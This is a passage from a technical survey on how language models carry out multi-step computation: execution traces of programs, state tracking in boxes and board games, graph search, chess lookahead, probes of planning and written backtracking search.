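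Such a decline does not prove that any single step is too hard. Balter and colleagues note that accuracy would also fall if every small operation had the same slight chance of error, and *A model of errors in transformers* describes such declines with a two-parameter formula.

Another experiment compared the probabilities that two Qwen3 models assigned to the openings of several explanations of how to split a product. Both models favoured splitting one number by place value, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36, over working through the columns or rounding and correcting. The test measures a preference for certain wording, not what the models do in a full solution. But if they do split products this way, they still have to compute a result such as 7 × 36 without writing the digit products.

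Models sometimes get steps of that size wrong. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examined how far Qwen2.5 models can multiply without a single error. Smaller models were more accurate on products that are common in ordinary text, which suggests memorisation. Larger models gave answers that were more often off by an exact multiple of ten, as people do when they lose a carry in long multiplication. They still struggled with products that have many carries, such as 34 × 29.

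Published traces show equally large steps. *Process or Result?* (2025) prints part of DeepSeek-R1's work on 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. Each line adds a whole partial product to the running total, such as 1,160,912,460,000 to reach 159,818,948,660,000. The model writes these totals from left to right, so each digit may depend on carries from columns it has not yet written. The paper's traces contain deliberately altered results, so this trace is evidence of the steps' size but not their accuracy.

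DeepSeek-R1 can also change the size of its steps partway through a calculation. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), it multiplied 420,107,355 by 931,062,128 and reached the right answer by adding 126,047,934,751,440 to 391,020,000,000,000,000. It then tried to check the sum but failed. It could not line the two numbers up and considered padding them with zeros to add them digit by digit.

Such detours probably explain much of the token use. Kreitner and colleagues found that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for one difficult calculation, whereas writing out every digit product of two 15-digit numbers takes about 2,300. A model that used steps this small from the start could work through the whole product twice in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

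## What happens when each step must update a large state?

The state of a process is everything needed to continue it. For a computer program, that is the value of every variable and the line to run next, and for a chess game it is the position on the board. A model that writes out a multiplication only has to track a running total, a carry and its place in the digits, but most procedures have a larger state. A single step usually changes only a small part of the state, but the trace has to keep the rest available for later steps.

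### Copying, retrieving and replacing

This program adds three numbers and prints the total next to a name:

```
name = "Ann"
total = 0
for x in [4, 7, 4]:
    total = total + x
print(name, total)
```

A trace can write out every variable after each line (a full-state trace), write only the variables that changed (a changes-only trace), or keep one complete copy of the state and replace it after each line (a single-copy trace). The table shows what the model would write while the program runs the loop:

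| Line just run | Full state | Changes only | Single copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| for | Ann, total 0, x 4 | x 4 | Ann, total 0, x 4, item 1 |
| total | Ann, total 4, x 4 | total 4 | Ann, total 4, x 4, item 1 |
| for | Ann, total 4, x 7 | x 7 | Ann, total 4, x 7, item 2 |
| total | Ann, total 11, x 7 | total 11 | Ann, total 11, x 7, item 2 |
| for | Ann, total 11, x 4 | x 4 | Ann, total 11, x 4, item 3 |
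| total | Ann, total 15, x 4 | total 15 | Ann, total 15, x 4, item 3 |

In the full-state trace, the latest entry always contains both numbers to add. The model mostly copies, and it writes "Ann" six times although the loop never uses the name.

The changes-only trace needs no copying, but the model has to search the earlier text for each value it needs. For the last addition, it takes x from the latest entry and total from the one before, and must ignore the older totals of 0 and 4. To print the name, it has to go back to the first line of the program. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulated Turing machine also recorded only its changes and relied on the same kind of search.

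With a single copy, the model reads only the program and the latest entry. This keeps the input short, but the model can't recover anything from earlier entries. The first and last numbers in the list are both 4, so "x 4" doesn't show whether 7 comes next or the loop is over. The copy therefore has to include the item number, which the other two formats leave implicit in the history.

Writing out the full state at every step makes the trace much longer, as with the Turing machine's tape. If a program has 50 variables and runs 1,000 lines that each change one of them, a full-state trace contains about 50,000 values and a changes-only trace about 1,000. A single-copy trace also requires writing 50,000 values, but the model never has to read more than 50 at a time.

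### Running Python programs

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters to write full-state traces, which give each line that a program ran, followed by the value of every local variable. On small artificial programs with loops and conditions, the model gave the right output for 41.5 per cent of programs when it wrote a trace and 20 per cent when it did not.

Programs written by people were harder. The researchers dropped 288 of their 500 test problems because the correct trace exceeded the model's 512-token output limit. On the other 212, after training on 374 problems, the model solved 5.1 per cent with a trace and 10.3 per cent without. The trace helped only after the model also trained on 17,000 programs it had written itself and millions of examples from other collections, which raised its score with a trace to 26.6 per cent. Adding only the model-written programs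 made direct answers worse.

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) compared all three formats in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*. They ran about 300,000 Python functions on automatically generated inputs, for a total of more than 1.5 million runs. They then fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the traces, with up to 8,192 tokens of text.

They also varied the size of the step in the single-copy format. Python translates each line of code into simpler instructions, called bytecode, which pass values to each other through a temporary store called the stack. The line `return text.find(",")` becomes five instructions: load the text, look up the "find" operation, load the comma, call the operation and return the result. One version of the model updated the state after every line and another after every instruction. Two more versions could jump ahead by one to ten lines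 or instructions, and always made the jump they predicted with the highest probability.

The table shows results on CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and on just under 100 functions with nested loops from MBPP, the collection Nye and colleagues had used. The model had to predict each function's output. The step counts seem to be averages over the runs that the model got right.

| What the model writes | CruxEval | Steps | MBPP loops | Steps |
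|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.3% | – | 47.3% | – |
| Full state | 78.7% | 10.8 | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| Changes only | 79.7% | 11.8 | 77.4% | 73.9 |
| Single copy, one line | 73.3% | 8.3 | 73.1% | 73.8 |
| Single copy, one instruction | 73.5% | 38.8 | 78.5% | 351.3 |
| Single copy, 1–10 lines | 60.8% | 2.9 | 43.0% | 15.4 |
| Single copy, 1–10 instructions | 62.5% | 22.4 | 65.6% | 139.8 |

Line-by-line traces of every kind did far better than direct answers. Copying the full state worked about as well as searching for the latest changes on CruxEval, but clearly worse on the longer MBPP runs.

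### Fewer hard steps or more easy ones

A smaller step is easier to get right, but a run needs more of them. On CruxEval, the single-copy models got the whole state right after 96.3 per cent of lines and 98.8 per cent of instructions. If errors were independent and every run had the average length, the share of correct runs would be

0.963^8.3 ≈ 73% for lines

0.988^38.8 ≈ 63% for instructions

The actual figures were 73.3 and 73.5 per cent. The estimate is right for lines and about ten points too low for instructions.

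In both versions, the share of runs with every state right was the same as the share with the right answer, so the gap does not come from runs that reached the right answer despite a wrong state along the way.

More probably, the errors cluster in particular runs. A hundred runs averaging 38.8 instructions contain 3,880 in total, and about 47 of those would go wrong at this rate. If the errors fell at random, about 37 runs would fail. Only 26 or 27 did, so failing runs would have contained nearly two errors each on average. A function that picks characters out of a string inside a loop could produce this pattern, because it repeats the same difficult operation.

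Differences in run length also affect the estimate. If half the runs took 10 instructions and half took 67.6, the average would still be 38.8, but independent errors would leave about 66 per cent of runs correct instead of 63. But failed runs were probably longer than successful ones, so the true average may be higher than reported, which would lower the estimate. Both effects also apply to lines, so the close match there may be partly luck.

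The same calculation fails for the full-state trace. Its reported accuracy per state was 86.4 per cent, which over 10.8 lines would leave only 21 per cent of runs correct, but 78.7 per cent were correct. A likely reason is that one mistake in a running trace makes many later states wrong too. About a quarter of these traces contained an error. If a little over half of the states in the traces with errors were wrong, the average accuracy across all traces would be about 86 per cent. So this figure probably does not measure strict step accuracy, the share of steps computed correctly given what the model had already written.

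### Operations that finer steps do not divide

On CruxEval, splitting lines into instructions barely helped. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues read through the errors and found that most involved strings. Some came from indexing, or picking out the character at a given position. Others came from Python's built-in string operations, such as `istitle()`, which checks whether every word begins with a capital letter. Python carries out each of these operations in a single instruction, so a trace of instructions contains the same hard step as a trace of lines.

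Indexing was hardest in the single-copy format. When a loop goes through a string one character at a time, a full-state trace shows which character the loop read last, and the model can continue from there. With a single copy, the model has to count from the start of the string each time. The researchers think this explains most of the five-point gap between the full-state and single-copy traces.

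The MBPP functions contain more calculations that can be split into instructions, and using instructions rather than lines as steps raised accuracy on them from 73.1 to 78.5 per cent. If errors were independent and each step were only as accurate as on CruxEval, about 6 per cent of these longer runs would have been correct with lines and 1 per cent with instructions. Reaching the observed scores would have required step accuracies of about 99.6 and 99.9 per cent. The content of each step evidently mattered at least as much as the number of steps.

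### Fourteen thousand steps

To test much longer runs, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used three simple programs. The first follows the Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1, and counts the steps until the number reaches 1. The second is a four-bit binary counter, and the third computes Fibonacci numbers. The first two programs ran on nine starting numbers from 4 to 3,038.

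On Collatz and the counter, the full-state model got four of the nine right, the changes-only model got five, and the single-copy model that updated one line at a time got eight. Its longest successful run was on the counter and took 14,055 lines. A trace that kept its whole history could not have fit that many steps into the 8,192 tokens used in training, even at one token per step.

If errors were independent, the model would need a step accuracy of about 99.995 per cent for an even chance of completing that run of 14,055 steps. But it repeats a small set of updates thousands of times, because four bits have only 16 possible settings and apart from them the program mainly counts its rounds. In both Collatz and the counter, the model failed on 2,620 and succeeded on 3,038, which suggests that failure depended on particular states and not just on length.

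Models that could jump one to ten lines at a time also solved eight of the nine Collatz cases, with 39 per cent of the steps, but only one of the counter cases. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues then used a search that checked each prediction against the true state to find the shortest route made up entirely of correct jumps. With this help the model solved all nine cases, and the longest took 1,520 steps instead of 14,055. The model could therefore compute larger steps, but its confidence was a poor guide to which ones it would get right.

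On MBPP, the same kind of search raised the accuracy of the model that jumped over instructions from 65.6 to 88.2 per cent, the highest in the comparison. The search can't be used in practice because it requires the correct states in advance, so this result is an upper limit.

### Newer models trained on traces

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added traces to a coding model's training data, but the model did not become clearly better at writing programs. Meta nevertheless tried the idea on a much larger scale. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces of more than 120 million Python functions, among other data. The model writes only the values that change and puts two dots in place of each of the others. Meta reports a score of 94.3 per cent on CruxEval output prediction.

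Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, had the model write out a trace for every function and measured 85.0 per cent accuracy. Strings were still the main problem, making up 73 per cent of the errors but 46 per cent of the correct outputs. On HumanEval, another set of short functions, 4.5 per cent of the answers were wrong, and in a further 4.1 per cent the trace ran past the limit of 8,000 tokens. Writing out the state after every line therefore caused almost as many failures as computing it wrongly.

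Rahmani then tested strings separately by nesting functions, so that each worked on the result of the last. With numbers, lists and five other data types, the model was right every time at five levels of nesting, although there were only ten tests per type. For strings, he kept only functions that the model could usually compute on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Accuracy fell to 75 per cent with two nested functions and 25 per cent with five. If the errors had been independent, it would have been 91 and 79 per cent.

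Writing out more intermediate results helped by only three to five points. Rahmani attributes this to inconsistent tokenisation, which also makes strings hard to compare. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own but not inside "a-.-.b", so a model looking for that token will miss it. Each nested function can change how the whole string splits into tokens. Strings may also become longer or more unusual as more functions are applied, which would make the later steps harder than the steps Rahmani used to select the functions.

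Another test had almost no difficult operations. Each line of a program rearranged the values of five variables, and the model had to give the final values after 8 to 128 lines. Code World Model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 also fell. Code World Model usually updated the values correctly, but it sometimes wrote the wrong next line of the program and then carried out that line faithfully. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model got 90 per cent of the 128-line runs right, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.9 per cent per step.

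The model had to copy each line from a program that was in full view. It may have lost its place, as models do when copying repetitive strings. Five variables can be rearranged in only 120 ways, so a program of 128 lines must repeat some lines. But losing its place can't be the whole explanation, because in the example Rahmani prints, the model writes a line that does not occur in the program.

In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Code World Model to respond to debugger commands such as "go to the next line", "finish this function" and "run until this line". Programmers use a debugger to pause a program and inspect its variables, and they rarely go through every line. These commands let the user choose how much of the program the model covers in one step. The model predicted the next state correctly more than 90 per cent of the time for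 each of the main forward commands.

The debugger was right 83.2 per cent of the time when it jumped from the start of a CruxEval function to the line that returns the result, and 77.9 per cent when it had to find that line itself. A smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters and trained from scratch on traces, scored 57.7 and 48.0 per cent on the same two tasks. The debugger's best score is close to the 85.0 per cent that Rahmani measured with a trace of every line, though the two tests used different prompts and the debugger had extra training. Armengol-Estapé's 8-billion-parameter model failed on half the functions when it answered directly, but a larger model with more training on traces could make the same jump for most of them.

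Both models still made more errors when Beck and colleagues had them skip a larger share of a function's states, and the small model's accuracy fell faster. Most errors were in variable values, while both models predicted quite reliably which line would run. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had found the same in models that jumped ahead. The path through a program often depends on a few simple conditions, but its variables can depend on every line the jump skips.

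### Boxes and boards

Ordinary prose usually records only what changes. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), Kim and Schuster gave models a description of what several boxes contained, followed by a series of operations that put objects in, took them out or moved them, and asked what a given box contained at the end. Of the models they tested without further training, only those in the GPT-3.5 family, which had been trained on large amounts of code, could do this to any real extent. A smaller model, T5, learned to do it after fine-tuning.

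A forward pass can answer such a question with one search if each operation names the object and both boxes. It must do more work if the text says "move whatever is in Box 1 to Box 2", because the contents of Box 2 then depend on what was in Box 1 before the move, which may depend on an earlier move. Writing out the boxes' contents after each operation would remove this chain of dependencies.

Later studies looked inside the network. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examined a simplified version of the task in which nothing moves. The model found where the text mentioned the box and retrieved the object from there, without updating a state. Fine-tuned versions of the model used mainly the same mechanism.

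Li, Guo and Andreas studied state updates in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), using rearrangements like those in Rahmani's test. Some of their transformers merged neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as in the shortcut for carries in addition. This method can combine 128 rearrangements in seven rounds. Other models first used a simple property of the sequence to rule out half of the possible results. Either way, a pass can rebuild the state without applying the operations one at a time, as long as the network has enough layers and has learned to use them.

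Board games offer the same choice between recording moves and recording positions. Suppose a chess game begins with these moves, each written as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5c6

To identify the piece now on c6, the model has to find the last move that ended there, which came from b5. The last move to b5 before that came from f1. No earlier move had ended on f1, so the piece is the white bishop that started there. A piece that has moved ten times would need a chain of ten such lookups unless the model had a shortcut. The usual notation for the last move, Bxc6, identifies the piece as a bishop and makes the chain unnecessary, so a small change in what each step records removes most of the serial work.

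Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues tested this in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2022), with moves written as pairs of squares. Transformers trained on enough games learned to track the pieces and choose legal moves from the move lists alone. With fewer games, adding information about the pieces during training helped.

In Othello, a move can flip whole rows of discs, so a disc's colour may depend on many earlier moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves for *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They could read the position of the discs from the model's internal vectors, and when they altered those vectors, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The model had learned to rebuild the board within a single forward pass, at least for games of the length it had seen.

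If the model writes out the board after every move, it no longer needs to rebuild the position, but it has to copy exactly. An ordinary chess move changes two squares and leaves 62 as they were. A game with 40 moves by each player produces 80 boards, or 5,120 squares, most of them empty, and it is easy to lose count in long rows of identical empty squares. The standard shorthand for chess positions replaces each run of empty squares with its length. After a pawn goes from e2 to e4, the fourth row changes from "8" to "4P3" and the second from "PPPPPPPP" to "PPPP1PPP". This is shorter, but the model has to count squares as well as copy them.

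### State in long data analyses

An agent that analyses data writes Python code, so the computer stores its results exactly, but the agent still has to know which results to use. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 tasks built from public data-analysis projects, with an average of 33 requests each. Variables in the Python session persist between requests, and a request depends on work done an average of 11.3 requests earlier.

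Some requests change a definition permanently, while others change it for only one question or return to an earlier version. In a task about Netflix markets, request 24 is about the top markets from request 23 but uses the scores from request 12, which were calculated before a penalty was introduced. Using the most recent scores would give the wrong answer, so the agent needs a record of which version of each table belongs to which request.

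Xu and colleagues tested five models, all released by early 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 48.45 per cent of requests correctly. Accuracy across the models fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Accuracy was highest on requests that set up an analysis, lower on those that made lasting changes, and lowest on those that made temporary changes or returned to earlier versions. Lost state may not explain the whole fall, because later requests may also have been harder in other ways.

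Xu and colleagues had an AI coding agent classify the errors, and people checked a sample. Between 52 and 69 per cent of each model's errors were related to the length of the session. The most common type was a correct calculation that started from a wrong earlier result. Errors spread the same way in a running trace, where one wrong state makes the later ones wrong. Models also often chose or restored the wrong version, but they forgot earlier information less often. Taking more steps per request did not reliably improve scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower.

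The researchers also cleared the Python session once during each task, so the agent had to rebuild its variables from the conversation. Accuracy on the remaining requests rose slightly in tasks where the agent had been doing badly or moderately well, and fell substantially where it had been doing well. Xu and colleagues conclude that a fresh start removes accumulated errors but also destroys good work. Some of this pattern could be due to chance, because they grouped the tasks by their scores on the same requests they then compared, and unusually low or high scores tend to move towards the average on a second attempt. A cleaner test would group the tasks by their scores before the reset.

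## Can one forward pass choose the next subgoal?

The code determines each step when a model traces a program, but a model looking for a proof or a plan has to choose its next step, which can be hard even when the step is only a few words long. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) gives an example in which Alice is a mammal and the task is to prove that she can shiver. With a single lookup in the rules provided, the model can validly infer either that Alice has fur or that she is warm-blooded. Fur leads only to the conclusion that she sheds, so a model that picks it can apply every later rule correctly and still not reach the goal. Warm blood leads to shivering. To choose correctly, the model has to work out what follows from each statement before it writes one.

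### One choice that settles the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task with exactly one such choice. In a path-star graph, several separate arms lead outwards from a start node. The model receives all the links in random order, the start, and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from start to goal. Here is a graph with three arms, where the start is S and the goal is T:

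M→T, S→R, K→D, A→F, S→B, D→P, S→K, B→M, R→A

The answer is S, B, M, T. Once the model has written B, it can look up the rest one link at a time, because only one link leads out of each later node. The difficulty is in choosing B over K and R, which the model can do from either end:

| Direction | Links followed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards from S | K→D→P, R→A→F, B→M→T | Only the arm that starts with B ends at T |
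| Backwards from T | T←M, M←B | The arm that ends at T starts with B |

Working forwards takes two lookups per arm, or six in total. Working backwards takes two lookups however many arms there are, because only one link leads into each node. A network could follow all the arms at once, so the serial depth is the same in both directions, but working forwards requires tracking many more paths. The task is a simple case of reachability, which in general needs high bandwidth.

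Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and the state-space model Mamba on 200,000 graphs of the same shape. All three learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they picked the right arm about as often as random guessing would. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that they failed even on graphs with two arms of five nodes each, counting the shared start.

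Bachmann and Nagarajan explain this by how language models are trained. At each position, the model sees the correct earlier tokens and predicts the next one. To predict M, it can look up the link that starts at B and ignore the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The cheat works for every node except the first, so only one token per example can train the model to work back from the goal. The model gets that token right only if every lookup in the chain is right. If each of *l* lookups could be any of *c* candidate operations, the model may have to try up to *c*^*l* combinations, or 10,000 with ten candidates and four lookups.

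To check this, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained models a random first node. The models nearly always followed that arm to its end, so they could complete a path but not choose the right one. Even small models learned the task when trained to write the path backwards from the goal, because reversing the answer makes every token easy to predict, as it does in addition.

Hiding the correct answer during training forced the models to predict all the nodes from the graph alone, which they usually couldn't learn to do at all. They succeeded on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

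### Making the choice learnable

Frydenlund (2025) showed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that models can learn the task with ordinary next-token training. He used eight-layer transformers and 100 million freshly generated examples, and first confirmed the failure on graphs with only nine nodes. Several small changes then made small graphs learnable. One was to let the goal be any node on the arm instead of always the last. Some training problems then have M as the goal, which takes only one lookup backwards, and the model can build on this to handle T.

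This change leaves the Clever Hans cheat available, so the cheat cannot be the whole reason for the failure. Frydenlund argues that the original task never gives the model an easier version of the problem to learn from. Masking some of the answer during training, or training on branching trees instead of single paths, also supplies easier versions. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) changed the training target instead. Models that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved a graph with five arms of length five, while models trained to predict several tokens at once failed.

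None of Frydenlund's methods worked well on larger graphs, even though his largest had only five arms and his longest arms had only 15 nodes. He also doubts that the task mainly tests planning. In one experiment, the models first had to write each arm's first node next to its last node, which doesn't require choosing between arms. They could usually list one set of nodes, first or last, correctly but couldn't match it with the other, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. Choosing an arm seems to be hard because it requires following several links within one pass.

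### Searching larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues used less regular graphs, with up to 41 nodes in their main experiment, and trained small transformers to name the next node on the way to a goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is roughly how many links a model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Randomly generated graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them had low accuracy at a lookahead of five. A six-layer model trained on 883 million examples, with every lookahead equally common, was nearly perfect on every type of graph they tested.

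These included star-shaped graphs. Frydenlund attributes the difference from Bachmann and Nagarajan's result to the training data, which mixed graphs of many shapes and sizes and so contained easier versions of the same problem. Saparov and colleagues' main models could also attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, which makes links in random order easier to follow.

Saparov and colleagues examined the attention patterns and found that the model searched from every node at once. The vector for each node stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged overlapping sets. If A reaches C and C reaches E, one merge establishes that A reaches E. The sets can double in size at every layer, as in the shortcut for carries. Six layers could in principle cover 64 nodes, but the model didn't always merge the largest sets available. A version trained on lookaheads of up to 12 handled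 lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing higher.

A single pass can therefore choose a step by searching, at least in small graphs. But as Saparov and colleagues increased the maximum graph size for an eight-layer model, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models did not reliably need less training. All these models were far smaller than today's language models, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

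### Chess moves without written search

Networks can choose well in chess, a much harder problem. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions from 10 million human games. The leading chess engine Stockfish had searched ahead from these positions and estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

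The table compares it with other programs on 10,000 puzzles, where the program had to find the whole sequence of moves, and in a tournament:

| Program | How it chooses a move | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | One pass per legal move | 95.4% | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, policy network | One pass | 56.1% | 1,777 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | One pass | 88.6% | 2,292 |
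| Leela Chess Zero with search | 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 99.8% | 2,711 |

The best network of Ruoss and colleagues evaluates each legal move in a separate pass, about 30 per position, and plays the one with the highest predicted value. This divides the choice into smaller judgements, as a written trace could. In a comparison of smaller networks, the version that chose a move in one pass solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, while the version that evaluated every move solved 83.3 per cent. Much of that gap probably comes from training data, because each position provides a value for every legal move but only one best move.

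Leela's policy network is better evidence that a single pass can choose a move, though Leela was considerably stronger with search. Neither result shows how the networks choose, since a good evaluation could come from recognising patterns without considering future moves.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines the internals of another Leela policy network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its vector for h4 should already affect its choice of the first move.

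They tested this by replacing the vector for one square at a time with the vector from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing the vector for the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing the vector for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A simple classifier trained on the network's vectors also identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

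Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that a weaker network failed and Leela solved, so their results don't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the first two moves ended on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, but this varied strongly with the position. Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead.

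*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) found a form of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, its internal vectors at the end of the first line already represented possible last words for the second, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line that ended in "habit". The model had chosen a target several words ahead and then written towards it. But it can find a rhyme by sound and association, and many words would do, so it does not have to work out which of several options leads to a distant goal.

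### What hidden states reveal about later steps

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether a model's vectors contain information about the rest of a trace. They trained small networks, called probes, to take the vector at a single position and predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. They used twelve datasets and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained to reason on these tasks.

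On one dataset, a parity task that required counting a given digit in a string, the probe could identify the right answer only after the model had finished counting. As the smaller model counted through the last four digits, the probability the probe gave to the right answer was 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and finally 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it stayed at chance until the last digit, then reached 0.94.

The probes could sometimes predict the answer early on questions about general knowledge, but less accurately than the model could answer directly. Xu and colleagues used this early signal to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning:

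| Task | Correct, direct answer | Correct, with a trace | Traces skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 46.8% | 80.9% | 0% |
| Are two points on the same cycle? | 45.4% | 96.6% | 0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 77.6% | 82.3% | 16.2% |
| MMLU | 78.8% | 91.4% | 12.4% |

Across all twelve datasets, the model skipped 2.8 per cent of its traces, and accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

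For the next two tokens, the smaller model's probes had the right token among their top five predictions more than half the time, but accuracy generally declined after that. They did better on tasks with repetitive traces, such as counting. The probes predicted the length of the reasoning well for counting and one other task, where it depends on the length of the input, but poorly for the cycle task, where it depends on the distance between the two points.

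Xu and colleagues conclude that the models plan only a short way ahead. Their results are good evidence that the models don't usually work out the whole solution before writing it, but weaker evidence about whether they can choose a subgoal. A model can select its next step before it has computed the answer or the exact wording of that step. Counting also doesn't require the model to choose what to do next. With one digit left, the model already had the running count and the digit in its input, so it probably could have computed the answer one step earlier, but the task didn't require it. A probe shows only what information it can extract from a vector, so it can't establish the most that a pass could compute.

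### Searching in writing

If a model can test a step and go back, it doesn't have to choose correctly the first time. The number game Countdown gives a simple example. The player combines a set of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) prints a search for the target 10 with the numbers 2, 3 and 5:

| Operation tried | Numbers left | What happens next |
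|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 3, 10 | Gives 13 or 7, so the search goes back |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 5, 6 | Gives 11 or 1, so the search goes back |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | 5 + 5 = 10, which is the target |

The first operation produces the target immediately but leaves a 3 that the player still has to use. A model that writes only the solution must detect this problem before its first step, while a model that writes out its search can detect it two short calculations later.

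In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer from scratch on written searches of this kind, including the dead ends. Simple search programs generated the 500,000 examples, and only 57 per cent of them reached a solution, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The model still solved more problems than models trained only on the shortest correct solutions, and Gandhi and colleagues put the improvement at 25 per cent.

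Writing out a search is not always the best use of extra tokens. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared a model that writes out its search, including backtracking, with one that writes solutions directly, giving both the same amount of computation. The direct model did better on ordinary Countdown. Its lead shrank, and in some cases reversed, when the researchers combined two Countdown problems to make the search deeper. This fits the idea that backtracking helps most when a wrong choice shows only after several steps.

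Even with backtracking, each pass has to propose a useful candidate. On a path-star graph with five arms, the model can guess and find the right arm in three attempts on average. Guessing becomes impractical when the model has to make many choices in a row. Ten choices with five options each give almost 10 million complete paths, but only 1,024 if the model can reliably narrow each choice to two options. Each pass therefore has less to do than in a direct answer, but keeping the trace short requires more of it as the number of choices grows.

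The model must also recognise when a path has failed. This is easy in Countdown, because only one number is left at the end and the model can compare it with the target. A failing proof may never reach an end, because the model can always add another valid line. To abandon it early, the model has to judge whether the current position is promising, which again requires some idea of where it leads. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trained models to write a special token when they should go back. Accuracy on Countdown improved considerably even when the models were not allowed to go back. The paper takes this as a sign that the token also serves as a judgement of the current state.

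After a failure, the model has to find where to resume. The Countdown traces label each position and repeat its remaining numbers when the search returns to it, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct them. But it still has to check which operations it has already tried there. Saparov and colleagues trained small models to continue a written graph search, including returning to earlier nodes with unexplored links. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tested, whereas searching within a pass needs more layers as the lookahead grows. Larger graphs still made the task harder to learn, and larger models did not reduce the total computation needed for training. They found the same difficulty when they split each step in two, with the model first selecting a visited node that had an unvisited neighbour and then naming the neighbour. To select that node, the model has to compare the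 graph's links with all the nodes it has visited. A trace could avoid this comparison by keeping a list of untried options and copying it forward, but this would make it longer, as happens with full-state traces of programs.

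## Why do models fail to learn steps they could compute?

One setting of the weights that computes a step is enough to prove that the step fits in one forward pass. But training has to reach such a setting from random weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. If no small change reduces the error noticeably, training stalls. This happened with four-digit multiplication, even though a two-layer network can compute the products.

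Parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a string is odd, shows the difference. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) build a small transformer that computes parity directly. Attention averages the bits, and a feed-forward network turns the average into an answer. With four bits, the average is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answers alternate between even and odd. With 100 bits, there are 101 possible averages, 0.01 apart, and the answer has to switch from each one to the next.

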